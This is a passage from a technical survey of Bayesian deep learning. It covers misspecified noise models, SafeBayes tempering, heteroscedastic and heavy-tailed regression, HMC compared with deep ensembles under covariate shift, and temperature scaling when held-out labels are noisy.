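When the noise model is wrong, averaging over the posterior can improve the log-likelihood while making the average prediction worse. Grünwald and van Ommen found that, up to about 100 examples, the posterior average had a better cumulative log-likelihood than the best single model in the family. They call this hypercompression. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of a gain as large as the one they saw at about 90 examples would have been below e⁻³⁰. A good log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a posterior average has found the right function.

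In a version with polynomials, the point estimate from unpenalised least squares overfitted even more than the posterior average. Cross-validation and two standard formulas for choosing the size of a model (AIC and BIC) also had severe problems. But in ridge regression with all 50 variables, cross-validation on squared error found a good penalty, while cross-validation on log-likelihood and choosing the penalty that made the training data most probable both failed. A point estimate tuned for squared error can therefore beat the standard posterior average here.

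The failure was milder when the easy points had a little noise too. It disappeared when the researchers fixed the noise variance well above 1/40, because the complex models could no longer benefit from a very small variance.

### How SafeBayes lowers the weight of the data

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, uses a tempered posterior. It raises the likelihood to a power η = 1/λ, called the learning rate, and chooses η from the data:

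1. Take a list of candidates, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each candidate, go through the examples in order. Before each one, compute the posterior from the earlier examples, and then average the loss −log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) over that posterior.
3. Add up the losses and keep the η with the smallest total.

The second step averages the losses of individual posterior samples, whereas the usual log-likelihood takes the logarithm of their averaged prediction. Suppose two samples give the observed target densities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged density is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. If both samples had given 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 either way. SafeBayes therefore penalises the disagreement between samples that made hypercompression possible. Choosing η by the usual log-likelihood gave values near 1 and did not help.

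In the main experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 on most runs and quickly settled on models of the right size. It needed about twice as many examples as in the control experiment to reach the same error, as expected, because half the examples in the main experiment carried almost no information. When the noise model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the standard posterior in averaging over model sizes. It did better than the standard posterior in ridge regression, because the prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

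The theory behind SafeBayes offers less assurance than these results, because its convergence theorem assumes that any two models' densities for a target differ by at most a fixed factor. Gaussian noise violates this assumption.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of setting η in simulated linear and binary regressions. One matches the information the data are expected to add, and another matches the spread of estimates from reweighted data. The third resamples the data and adjusts η until the posterior's intervals cover the fitted value at the nominal rate. This method, from Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin, tended to give the best coverage, as expected, since it is the only one of the four designed for coverage. In some examples the model was so wrong that no η could correct for it.

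### When to weaken the likelihood and when to strengthen it

An η of 0.4 corresponds to λ = 2.5, so SafeBayes weakens the likelihood, whereas a cold posterior strengthens it. A low temperature helps when the targets are more reliable than the likelihood implies, as with labels that several people agreed on, and a high temperature helps when the targets contain less information than the likelihood implies.

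Shared errors are a common reason for the second fault. Suppose a chemist takes ten readings of one sample in a single batch. Each reading has an error variance of 1, half of it from a calibration error shared across the batch. The average of the readings has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, but a model with independent noise gives 0.1. With a flat prior, setting η = 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18 gives the posterior the correct width.

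A posterior can have both faults on one data set. In the example with two noise levels, suppose a network estimates a separate average for each half. The posterior variance is five times too large in the quiet half, which η = 5 would correct, and too small in the noisy half, which η = 0.56 would correct. No single learning rate corrects both halves, and no fixed η changes the learned noise level of 1.118 once there are plenty of data. Modelling the noise correctly fixes both the posterior variance and the learned noise level.

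### From linear models to networks

The result about the limit applies to any likelihood, including one built on a network. The mechanism behind hypercompression can also occur in networks, because an average of different Gaussian predictions is generally not Gaussian and so lies outside the assumed family. A network with many weights has at least as much freedom to fit noisy points as a regression with 50 coefficients. The closest match to that regression is a network with fixed hidden layers and a Bayesian last layer, which is a linear model.

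It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", since few real data sets are half noiseless, and they say further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data. They experimented only with linear models, so their results don't show how large the effect would be in a network, or whether an η of about 0.4 would be a sensible choice for one.

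They also had exact formulas for every posterior. With 25 candidate values of η and 100 examples, SafeBayes computes 2,500 posteriors. This takes little time in linear regression, but a network would need a sampling run for each posterior. A modeller could update the posterior less often, but would still have to separate the effect of η from the sampler's bias.

### Learning noise that varies with the input

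The direct remedy for unequal noise is a network that predicts a variance σ²(x) as well as a mean μ(x). Up to a constant, its loss for one example is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)).

In the example with two noise levels, the ideal solution has σ = 0.5 in one half and 1.5 in the other. Ordinary training often fails to find it, for two reasons.

One problem is that the loss has no minimum. If the mean passes exactly through a single training target, the squared error there is zero and that example's loss is log σ, which falls without limit as σ approaches zero. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, proved that the loss is unbounded in a theory of very flexible models, and that penalising only the mean or only the variance does not fix this. With penalties on both, they observed sharp transitions, as the penalties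 changed, between networks that fitted every target with almost no noise and networks that predicted a constant and treated all the variation as noise. Good calibration occurred in a fairly narrow region between these extremes, and repeated runs varied substantially.

Gaussian priors on the weights of both networks supply the two penalties, so Bayesian training avoids the problem of the missing minimum. But the widths of the priors then affect how much of the scatter the model fits as signal.

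The other problem arises during optimisation. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) traces it to the gradient for the mean, which is the error divided by σ²(x). If the error and the predicted σ are both 1 at one point and both 0.1 at another, the gradient is 1 at the first point and 10 at the second, so training concentrates on the point that already fits well. The badly fitted region keeps its large predicted variance and has less and less influence on training.

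One experiment trained a network to predict both the mean and the variance of a sine curve with Gaussian noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network had still not learned part of the curve and predicted a large variance there instead. Training on squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates. A modeller could easily mistake the leftover error for noisy targets.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), which the optimiser treats as a fixed weight. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. With β = 0.5, the two points above both have a gradient of 1. On a simulated robot task, β = 0.5 reduced the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and raised the log-likelihood from 18.7 to 24.7. On 12 standard regression data sets, it matched the most accurate method on seven, while the ordinary loss did so on five. Plain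 squared error did so on all 12, so learning the variance still tended to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Stirn et al. (2023), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, go further and prevent the variance from affecting how the mean trains at all. Their mean predictions are provably as accurate as those of a network trained on squared error. However, the network must then predict the variance from features learned for the mean, which may not contain the necessary information.

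#### Adding uncertainty about the weights

All of these methods produce point estimates. In *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) added a Laplace approximation around one trained network. Their network predicts μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ², because the Gaussian log-likelihood has a single peak in these two quantities. They also used the approximation to set the prior variance of each layer during training, without validation data.

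To test this on known noise, they rotated images of handwritten digits and trained networks to predict the angle. The standard deviation of the noise in the targets depended on the digit, ranging from 1 degree for a zero to 100 degrees for a nine. They did the same with images of ten kinds of clothing. The table gives the log-likelihood of test targets.

| Model | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
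| One noise level, averaged over weights | −5.55 | −5.54 |
| Input-dependent noise, point estimate | −5.32 | −5.35 |
| Input-dependent noise, averaged over weights | −5.30 | −5.34 |

Modelling the noise correctly improved the score by about 0.2, and averaging over the weights added 0.01 or 0.02. If all ten digits are equally common, the true distribution would score about −4.9, so the models left much of the noise pattern unlearned. The method of Stirn et al. did worse on the clothing than the model with one noise level (−5.78), because the noise depends on the kind of garment but the angle does not.

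Averaging helped more on small data sets where the point estimate was badly overconfident. With the usual mean and variance outputs, it raised the log-likelihood from −6.03 to −2.47 on Boston house prices and from −2.26 to −0.93 on wine quality. With the alternative outputs, the point estimates were already much better, and averaging improved results slightly on six of eight data sets and worsened them on two. Immer and colleagues' averaging formula adds variance but leaves the mean prediction unchanged, so the gains come from wider intervals rather than more accurate predictions. The approximation also covers only one region of good fit.

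Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, estimate the noise separately from sampling the posterior. They first train a network for the mean on squared error, then train a second network to learn the noise variance from the squared residuals. With that variance fixed, they sample the mean network's weights using a version of SGLD. They can then repeat the variance and sampling steps with the new average prediction.

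This method had a lower error than sampling the mean and variance together on all eight standard data sets. The difference was large on energy (0.70 against 2.08) and negligible on some others. The log-likelihood improved on six data sets but worsened on Boston house prices (−2.92 against −2.57) and yacht (−1.29 against −0.64). The mean predictions were no more accurate overall than those of a single network trained on squared error, which had the lower error on four of the eight data sets. Much of the gain over joint sampling may therefore come from avoiding the training problem that Seitzer and colleagues identified.

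Yi and Bessa also simulated the deformation of materials with random internal structure, and repeated the simulations often enough to measure the true noise. Separate training again did better than joint sampling for both the mean and the noise. Its noise estimate was about as good as that of the best network trained with β-NLL, a point-estimate method.

Learning the noise variance from residuals assumes that the predicted mean has not already fitted the noise. In least squares with k coefficients and n examples, the average squared residual on the training data is σ²(1 − k/n), where σ² is the true noise variance. With 50 coefficients and 100 examples, that is half the true variance. A flexible network can underestimate the noise in the same way unless regularisation or separate data prevent it.

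### Heavy-tailed noise

Noise may not be Gaussian even if it has the same distribution everywhere. An assay occasionally fails completely, or someone types a decimal point in the wrong place. Suppose five readings of a constant are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 11. A Gaussian model with a flat prior estimates the constant as 3.0 and the noise standard deviation as 4.0, both far too high because of the one bad reading.

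The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, which means that it gives large errors a higher probability. For a scale of 1 and ν degrees of freedom, a reading at distance r from the estimate pulls on it with a strength of

(ν + 1)r/(ν + r²).

Under the Student-t model with ν = 4, the pull is 1 at a distance of 1 and only 0.48 at a distance of 10. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the pulls would be 1 and 10. The most probable value for the five readings under the Student-t model is 1.1.

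Another robust likelihood mixes two Gaussians. Suppose 95% of readings have a noise standard deviation of 1 and the other 5% are gross errors with a standard deviation of 10. By Bayes' rule, a reading 1 unit from the prediction has a 1% probability of being a gross error, and one 4 units away has a 94% probability. The model gives less weight to readings that are more likely to be gross errors, much as a label-error matrix allows for wrong class labels.

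Checking coverage at only one level can miss heavy tails. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a Gaussian model with plenty of data learns the correct variance of 3. Its 95% intervals cover 96% of new targets, which is close to the target level, but its 80% intervals cover 89%, and its 99.9% intervals miss about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Seitzer and colleagues found that networks with a Student-t likelihood matched the best log-likelihood on 10 of the 12 regression data sets, compared with three for networks with the ordinary Gaussian loss. Each matched the lowest error on only five. On the robot task, the Student-t likelihood raised the log-likelihood to 30.4, but its error of 0.00117 was higher than β-NLL's 0.00096.

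The noise need not have had heavy tails to produce these scores. A Gaussian whose variance is uncertain can also give a Student-t prediction, and Seitzer and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from allowing for wrongly estimated variances. The comparison used point estimates of the weights rather than averaging over posterior samples, so it shows the value of a better noise model only for point estimates.

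Discounting distant targets is harmful when they are correct. In one task, a model was trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss and a learned variance to predict how a pushed object slides. It assigned high noise to a fraction of the examples and stopped fitting them. These were the most important examples, because they captured the physical interactions the model was supposed to learn. A robust likelihood carries the same risk, since a rare event and a recording error can look identical in the training data.

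### A bias shared by every target

Unlike the faults described so far, a constant bias in the targets leaves no trace in the residuals. Suppose every target is y = f(x) + b + ε, where b is unknown and the same for all targets. The likelihood depends on f and b only through their sum, so f with a bias of b fits as well as f + 1 with a bias of b − 1. If the model allows any constant shift in f and the prior on f does not favour one level over another, the posterior for b is the same as its prior, however many targets there are.

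An informative prior helps only a little. Suppose f is a constant θ with an N(0,100) prior, and b has an N(0,1) prior. With unlimited data, θ + b is known exactly, but the variance of b falls only from 1 to 100/101, or about 0.99. The variance of θ is then also about 0.99, because θ equals the known sum minus b.

If the modeller leaves out the bias b, more data make the result worse. Suppose b is 0.5, the noise standard deviation is 1 and the prior on θ is flat.

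| Measurements | Coverage of θ by 95% intervals | Coverage of new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 95% |
| 16 | 48% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95% |

The interval for θ shrinks around θ + 0.5, while the intervals for new measurements remain calibrated because those measurements contain the same bias. Neither a test set from the same instrument nor agreement between posterior samples can therefore reveal the problem. The networks for molecular simulation similarly agreed with one another on errors that came from their shared training method.

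Detecting the bias requires information from outside these targets, such as a reference sample with a known value or a second instrument that works on a different principle. If the chemist measures a known standard 25 times with the same instrument, the average error estimates b with a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2. Including those readings in the likelihood corrects the estimate of θ for the bias and carries the remaining uncertainty about b into the posterior.

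## Sampled posteriors compared with independently trained ensembles and single networks

The amount by which a deep ensemble outperforms a single network measures the benefit of averaging varied networks, and any further improvement from averaging over posterior samples measures what sampling adds.

The largest comparisons use standard benchmark data with no added target noise, so they do not show how the difference between the methods changes as the targets become noisier.

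### The full HMC study

Izmailov and colleagues ran the most computationally intensive comparison, testing their HMC samples against several methods that need less computation. The table gives their results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. For HMC and SGLD, the numbers of networks and epochs are for one chain. The last column gives results on test photographs with artificial corruption, such as blur or noise.

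| Method | Networks averaged | Epochs of training | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 50 | 800 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 900 | 10,000 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 240 | about 20 million | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On the ordinary test images, HMC was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network, and the deep ensemble was 5.1 points more accurate, about four-fifths of HMC's gain. SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC, and one SGLD chain took less computation than the deep ensemble. On these images, sampling therefore improved accuracy more than averaging independently trained networks did, but the accuracy of the sampling made little difference.

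The three HMC chains took 60 million epochs' worth of training, 2,400 times as much as the deep ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues treat HMC as a reference for judging other methods and do not recommend it for practical use.

HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 (120 samples) and the IMDB film reviews (1,200 samples). These results depend on the chains having converged well enough, which the available checks support but cannot prove.

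None of the methods used data augmentation, which probably lowered all the accuracies. The small-batch sampler of Wenzel and colleagues reached 91.1% with augmentation and a cold posterior, higher than any figure in the table. Practitioners would normally use augmentation, which might change the ranking.

HMC was not clearly the best-calibrated method. On both CIFAR data sets, the single network had the highest ECE and the averaging methods had similar ECEs, though mean-field inference did particularly well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the single network was very overconfident and the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and mean-field inference matched confidence to accuracy most closely.

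The individual HMC samples were often overconfident as well. For some test photographs, some samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Averaging can produce calibrated probabilities from networks that are individually far too confident. For example, if 70% of the samples give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other 30% give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70, which is well calibrated if such predictions are right 70% of the time.

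On five small regression data sets, Izmailov and colleagues used a network with 50 hidden units that predicted a mean and a standard deviation. HMC usually had a lower error and a better log-likelihood than a single network, SGLD and three other approximations. On Boston house prices, two approximations built from a single training run had slightly lower errors but much worse log-likelihoods. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble, so we can't tell how much of HMC's advantage came from sampling the posterior and how much came from averaging predictions.

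HMC was slightly better than the deep ensemble at assigning lower confidence to images from an unfamiliar data set. The probability that a random CIFAR-100 image received lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the deep ensemble. When images of house numbers replaced CIFAR-100, the probabilities were 0.881 and 0.853. A method designed for this task did much better than both on the house numbers, reaching 0.991.

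### The reversal on corrupted inputs

HMC was the most accurate method in the table on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images but the least accurate on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for both the single network and the deep ensemble and 11 for SGLD. These figures are averages over 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

Two variants of SGLD matched HMC's predictions on the corrupted images more closely than SGLD did, but they were no more accurate, reaching only 76.4% and 73.4%. A method's robustness may therefore come from its errors in approximating the posterior.

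The handwritten-digit test from the temperature experiments included test images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. A single HMC sample classified about 20% of these images correctly, while an ordinary network classified nearly 60% correctly. Averaging HMC samples made up for their lower individual accuracy on clean images, but not at this noise level.

### Weights that the training data leave unconstrained

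*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. In the handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies each of these zeros by a weight, so every value of that weight fits the training data equally well. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

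Noise in the test images makes these pixels non-zero, and each posterior sample multiplies them by random numbers. Suppose 100 such weights lead into one hidden unit, each with a prior variance of 0.2, and each pixel now has a value of 0.5 or −0.5. The extra input to the hidden unit then varies across posterior samples with a variance of

0.2 × 100 × 0.5² = 5,

or a standard deviation of 2.24.

Averaging many samples does not remove this effect. If the rest of the image contributes zero to a ReLU unit, the unit should output zero. But it sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones, so its average output is 2.24/√(2π), or about 0.89. In a linear model, the positive and negative errors would cancel in the mean prediction.

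Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem by pushing unused weights towards zero, so the corner pixels have almost no effect on the network's output, whatever their values. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it is protected too. This protection comes from weight decay rather than independent training, because without weight decay the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

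The same argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. Suppose two thermometers always agreed during training. The data then constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. If one thermometer later fails, the disagreement shifts each posterior sample's prediction by a random amount. The most probable set of weights gives both thermometers equal weight, so its prediction depends only on their average reading.

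To test this, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to digit images along different directions. HMC and a single network were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. The single network was very robust to noise along the 50 directions with the least variation, but HMC was not. The theory also covers convolutional networks, where the constant combinations occur within small patches of the image.

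How badly HMC failed depended on how the test images were changed. With a convolutional network trained on the digits, HMC remained competitive when the images were rotated, sheared or shifted. Under simulated fog, one version of HMC was no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble of ten networks was over 90% accurate. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the larger 20-layer network was 44% accurate with HMC and 69% accurate with ordinary training.

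Giving the first-layer weights a prior covariance of αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and ε is a small constant, made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in several tests. Under this prior, weights along directions in which the inputs never vary have a variance of only ε. HMC still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped against added noise but made little difference on average.

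Kobialka and colleagues derived a similar result for networks with more weights than necessary. Near a good fit, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in every direction in weight space that leaves the training predictions unchanged. This variance causes errors only if moving in such a direction changes the predictions on new inputs. Shifting output weight between two identical hidden units, for example, never changes the predictions.

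This explanation concerns noise in the inputs, not in the training targets. The weight on an always-black pixel keeps its prior spread whether the training labels are right or wrong. But target noise could make the problem worse in directions where the inputs vary only slightly. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, the posterior variance of one weight is

1/(1/α² + nv/σ²),

where α² is its prior variance, n is the number of examples, v is the mean square of its input and σ² is the noise variance. With α² = 1, n = 1,000 and v = 0.01, raising the noise variance from 1 to 10 increases the posterior variance from 0.09 to 0.50. Neither of the two HMC papers tested noisy targets and changed inputs together.

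### Adding local variation to a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble usually covers several regions of well-fitting weights but has only one network in each. Adding the posterior variation within each region should, in theory, improve the ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two image data sets, a set of film reviews and a molecular regression problem. They trained 30 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, and formed ensembles of up to 20.

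They used three approximations of the posterior around each trained network. The first, SWAG, continues training at a constant step size and fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through. The second is a Laplace approximation over only the last layer, and the third refines it with a more flexible distribution. They also tested the mean of the SWAG distribution as a point estimate.

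The table gives each method's average rank among the five, where 1 is best.

| Method | Log-likelihood, 1 network | Log-likelihood, 5 | Log-likelihood, 20 | ECE, 1 network | ECE, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| SWAG centre only | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
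| Refined Laplace | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Local variation clearly helped a single network, but in ensembles of 20 the two kinds of point estimate ranked best on both measures. The main exception was the molecular data, where some Bayesian ensembles were still marginally better.

Performance had levelled off by 200 random draws, so a shortage of draws did not cause the result. Equal weighting of the networks did not cause it either, because the weights came out almost exactly equal when Jordahn and colleagues chose them on validation data. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* also found little difference between equal weights and weights optimised for the combined prediction. Weighting each Bayesian network by its own estimated score reduced accuracy and lost the uncertainty, probably because one network received nearly all the weight.

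The local distributions seem to have been too wide for use in an ensemble. On the image data, narrowing them improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full width and the ordinary deep ensemble, although the advantage faded as the ensemble grew.

One possible reason is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each approximation separately, and an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident. Suppose three networks answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8, and their errors are independent. The averaged prediction is right 89.6% of the time, but its average confidence is only 0.70 (0.8 when all three networks agree and 0.6 when they don't). Real networks make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller, but extra spread within each network adds to it.

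The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar data, but the large ones made worse predictions on data like the training set. SWAG also needs much more memory, because it stores up to 100 earlier versions of each network's weights.

The study does not test the exact posterior, because none of these approximations draws samples with a Markov chain. When Sommer and colleagues started a microcanonical chain from each network in a deep ensemble, the log-likelihood improved on all six of their regression data sets. Their chains could move away from the trained networks, whereas a normal distribution around each network cannot match a region with a more complicated shape. Their networks were also much smaller, so the two studies don't show whether better sampling would help in large classifiers.

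### A deep ensemble as a kind of posterior

The contrast between the two methods is less sharp if the prior can depend on the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network with a completely flexible prior, chosen to make the training data as probable as possible. The probability of the data under a prior is

p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw,

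which is the average likelihood over the prior. This average is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the weights with the greatest likelihood. Bayes' rule then leaves the prior unchanged, because all those weights fit equally well. If independent training finds several of them, averaging their predictions is a posterior average.

This gives deep ensembles a Bayesian interpretation, but the resulting posterior has a weakness when targets are noisy, because the weights with the greatest likelihood include those that fit the errors in the targets most closely. A prior fixed in advance also gives probability to networks that fit the errors less closely. In practice, weight decay and early stopping keep a deep ensemble from fitting the errors as closely as possible.

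### Changes in real data

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested approximate Bayesian methods on six data sets from the WILDS collection. The inputs change for practical reasons, such as when photographs come from new wildlife cameras or satellite images come from later years. As in Jordahn's study, they compared single networks, deep ensembles and ensembles of approximations, but did not include Markov chain sampling. They also reported a signed version of ECE, which shows whether predictions are overconfident or underconfident.

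On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate than single networks and usually less overconfident. Adding SWAG or dropout to each network brought only a small further gain. When predictions were already fairly well calibrated, averaging tended to make them underconfident. On a regression task that estimated household wealth in Africa from satellite images, all the methods had similar accuracy, but ensembles of approximations were generally better calibrated than an ordinary deep ensemble.

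Ensembles gave no benefit when fine-tuning DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to classify toxic comments and predict the star ratings of product reviews. Mean-field inference was the most accurate method on both tasks. SWAG made the least confident predictions, which helped on the comments but led to underconfidence on the reviews.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all their networks started from the same pretrained weights and stayed in the same region of good fit. This is plausible because averaging nearly identical networks removes few errors. But the image ensembles still improved, although their networks also shared pretrained weights and had different random starts only in the last layers. The shared start therefore does not fully explain the failure. Both text tasks also used the same architecture.

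The study also measured how closely each method matched HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10. Ensembles of approximations came closest. On corrupted images, even SWAG or dropout applied to a single network came closer than a deep ensemble. HMC predicts badly on these images, so a close match indicates a better approximation of the posterior but not a better classifier.

### Comparisons at similar compute

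Whether sampling or independent training performs better can depend on the amount of training. *VIKING* (2025), which introduces a new variational method, compared it with SGLD and a deep ensemble of five networks at similar compute budgets. The deep ensemble made the best predictions but was not the best calibrated. SGLD did poorly on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, probably because it needed more training steps or better settings. In the HMC study, where each chain ran for 10,000 epochs, SGLD was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

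For small regression networks, sampling can give better results than an ensemble in the same time. Kobialka and colleagues found this on the airfoil data when they compared ten chains with 125 independently trained networks. But in the molecular-force experiments, the deep ensemble did as well as several SGLD chains with much less training. Full-data samplers are practical for small networks, which may explain part of the difference.

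### Temperature scaling of a single network

If the aim is only to improve calibration, the cheapest baseline is temperature scaling. It divides each class score z_c by a number t, chosen on held-out data, before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c/t) / Σ exp(z_k/t).

For example, if two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the classifier's confidence is 0.98 at t = 1 and 0.88 at t = 2. The most probable class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

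The HMC study compared its posterior averages only with a single network without temperature scaling. That network was overconfident, which temperature scaling can often correct, so its high ECE is weak evidence that good calibration requires averaging. Scaling could not have removed HMC's lead in accuracy, because it doesn't change which class a network predicts.

Temperature scaling works badly if the held-out labels are noisy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* tested it on three kinds of medical image, using networks trained on clean labels. Uniform noise changed 20% of the held-out labels, and the test labels were clean. The table gives the ECE for a 50-layer network.

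| Images | No scaling | Scaled on clean labels | Scaled on noisy labels | Noisy labels with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Skin lesions | 1.7% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12.9% | 2.5% |

In all three cases, scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling. Wrong labels make the classifier appear less accurate than it is, so the method chooses too large a t and lowers the confidence too far. The skin-lesion network was 91% accurate on seven classes. With 20% of labels wrong, its predictions match only about 73% of them (0.8 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.2/6). Lowering its confidence to 73% would make it 18 percentage points too low, close to the measured ECE of 16.5%.

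The correction uses the known noise rate and the formula from the classification experiments to estimate the clean accuracy within each group of predictions, then sets t to match that estimate. The result was nearly as good as scaling on clean labels for the chest and colon images, and still better than no scaling for the skin lesions. The noise rate need not be exact, since a fairly wide range of values around the true one also worked much better than ignoring the noise.

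In a more realistic test, the training labels were noisy too, and the researchers estimated the noise from them. With 20% noise, accuracy on the colon images fell only from 85.3% to 84.5%. Uncorrected scaling on the noisy labels raised the ECE from 3.4% to 12.5%, while the corrected method lowered it to 2.6%. The correction failed on the chest X-rays, where one class dominates and the noise is hard to estimate. With 5% noise, it gave an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for uncorrected scaling.

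*Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) reported that a few per cent of wrong labels were enough to stop ordinary temperature scaling from finding the best temperature, t.

Held-out labels can also mislead even when no annotator has made a mistake. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied images and sentences on which human annotators disagreed. In all nine comparisons, temperature scaling fitted to a single label per example gave worse probabilities than temperature scaling fitted to the full distribution of human answers. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, differed by 0.002 to 0.134. When examples have several annotations, calibrating on all of them is better than calibrating on the majority vote.
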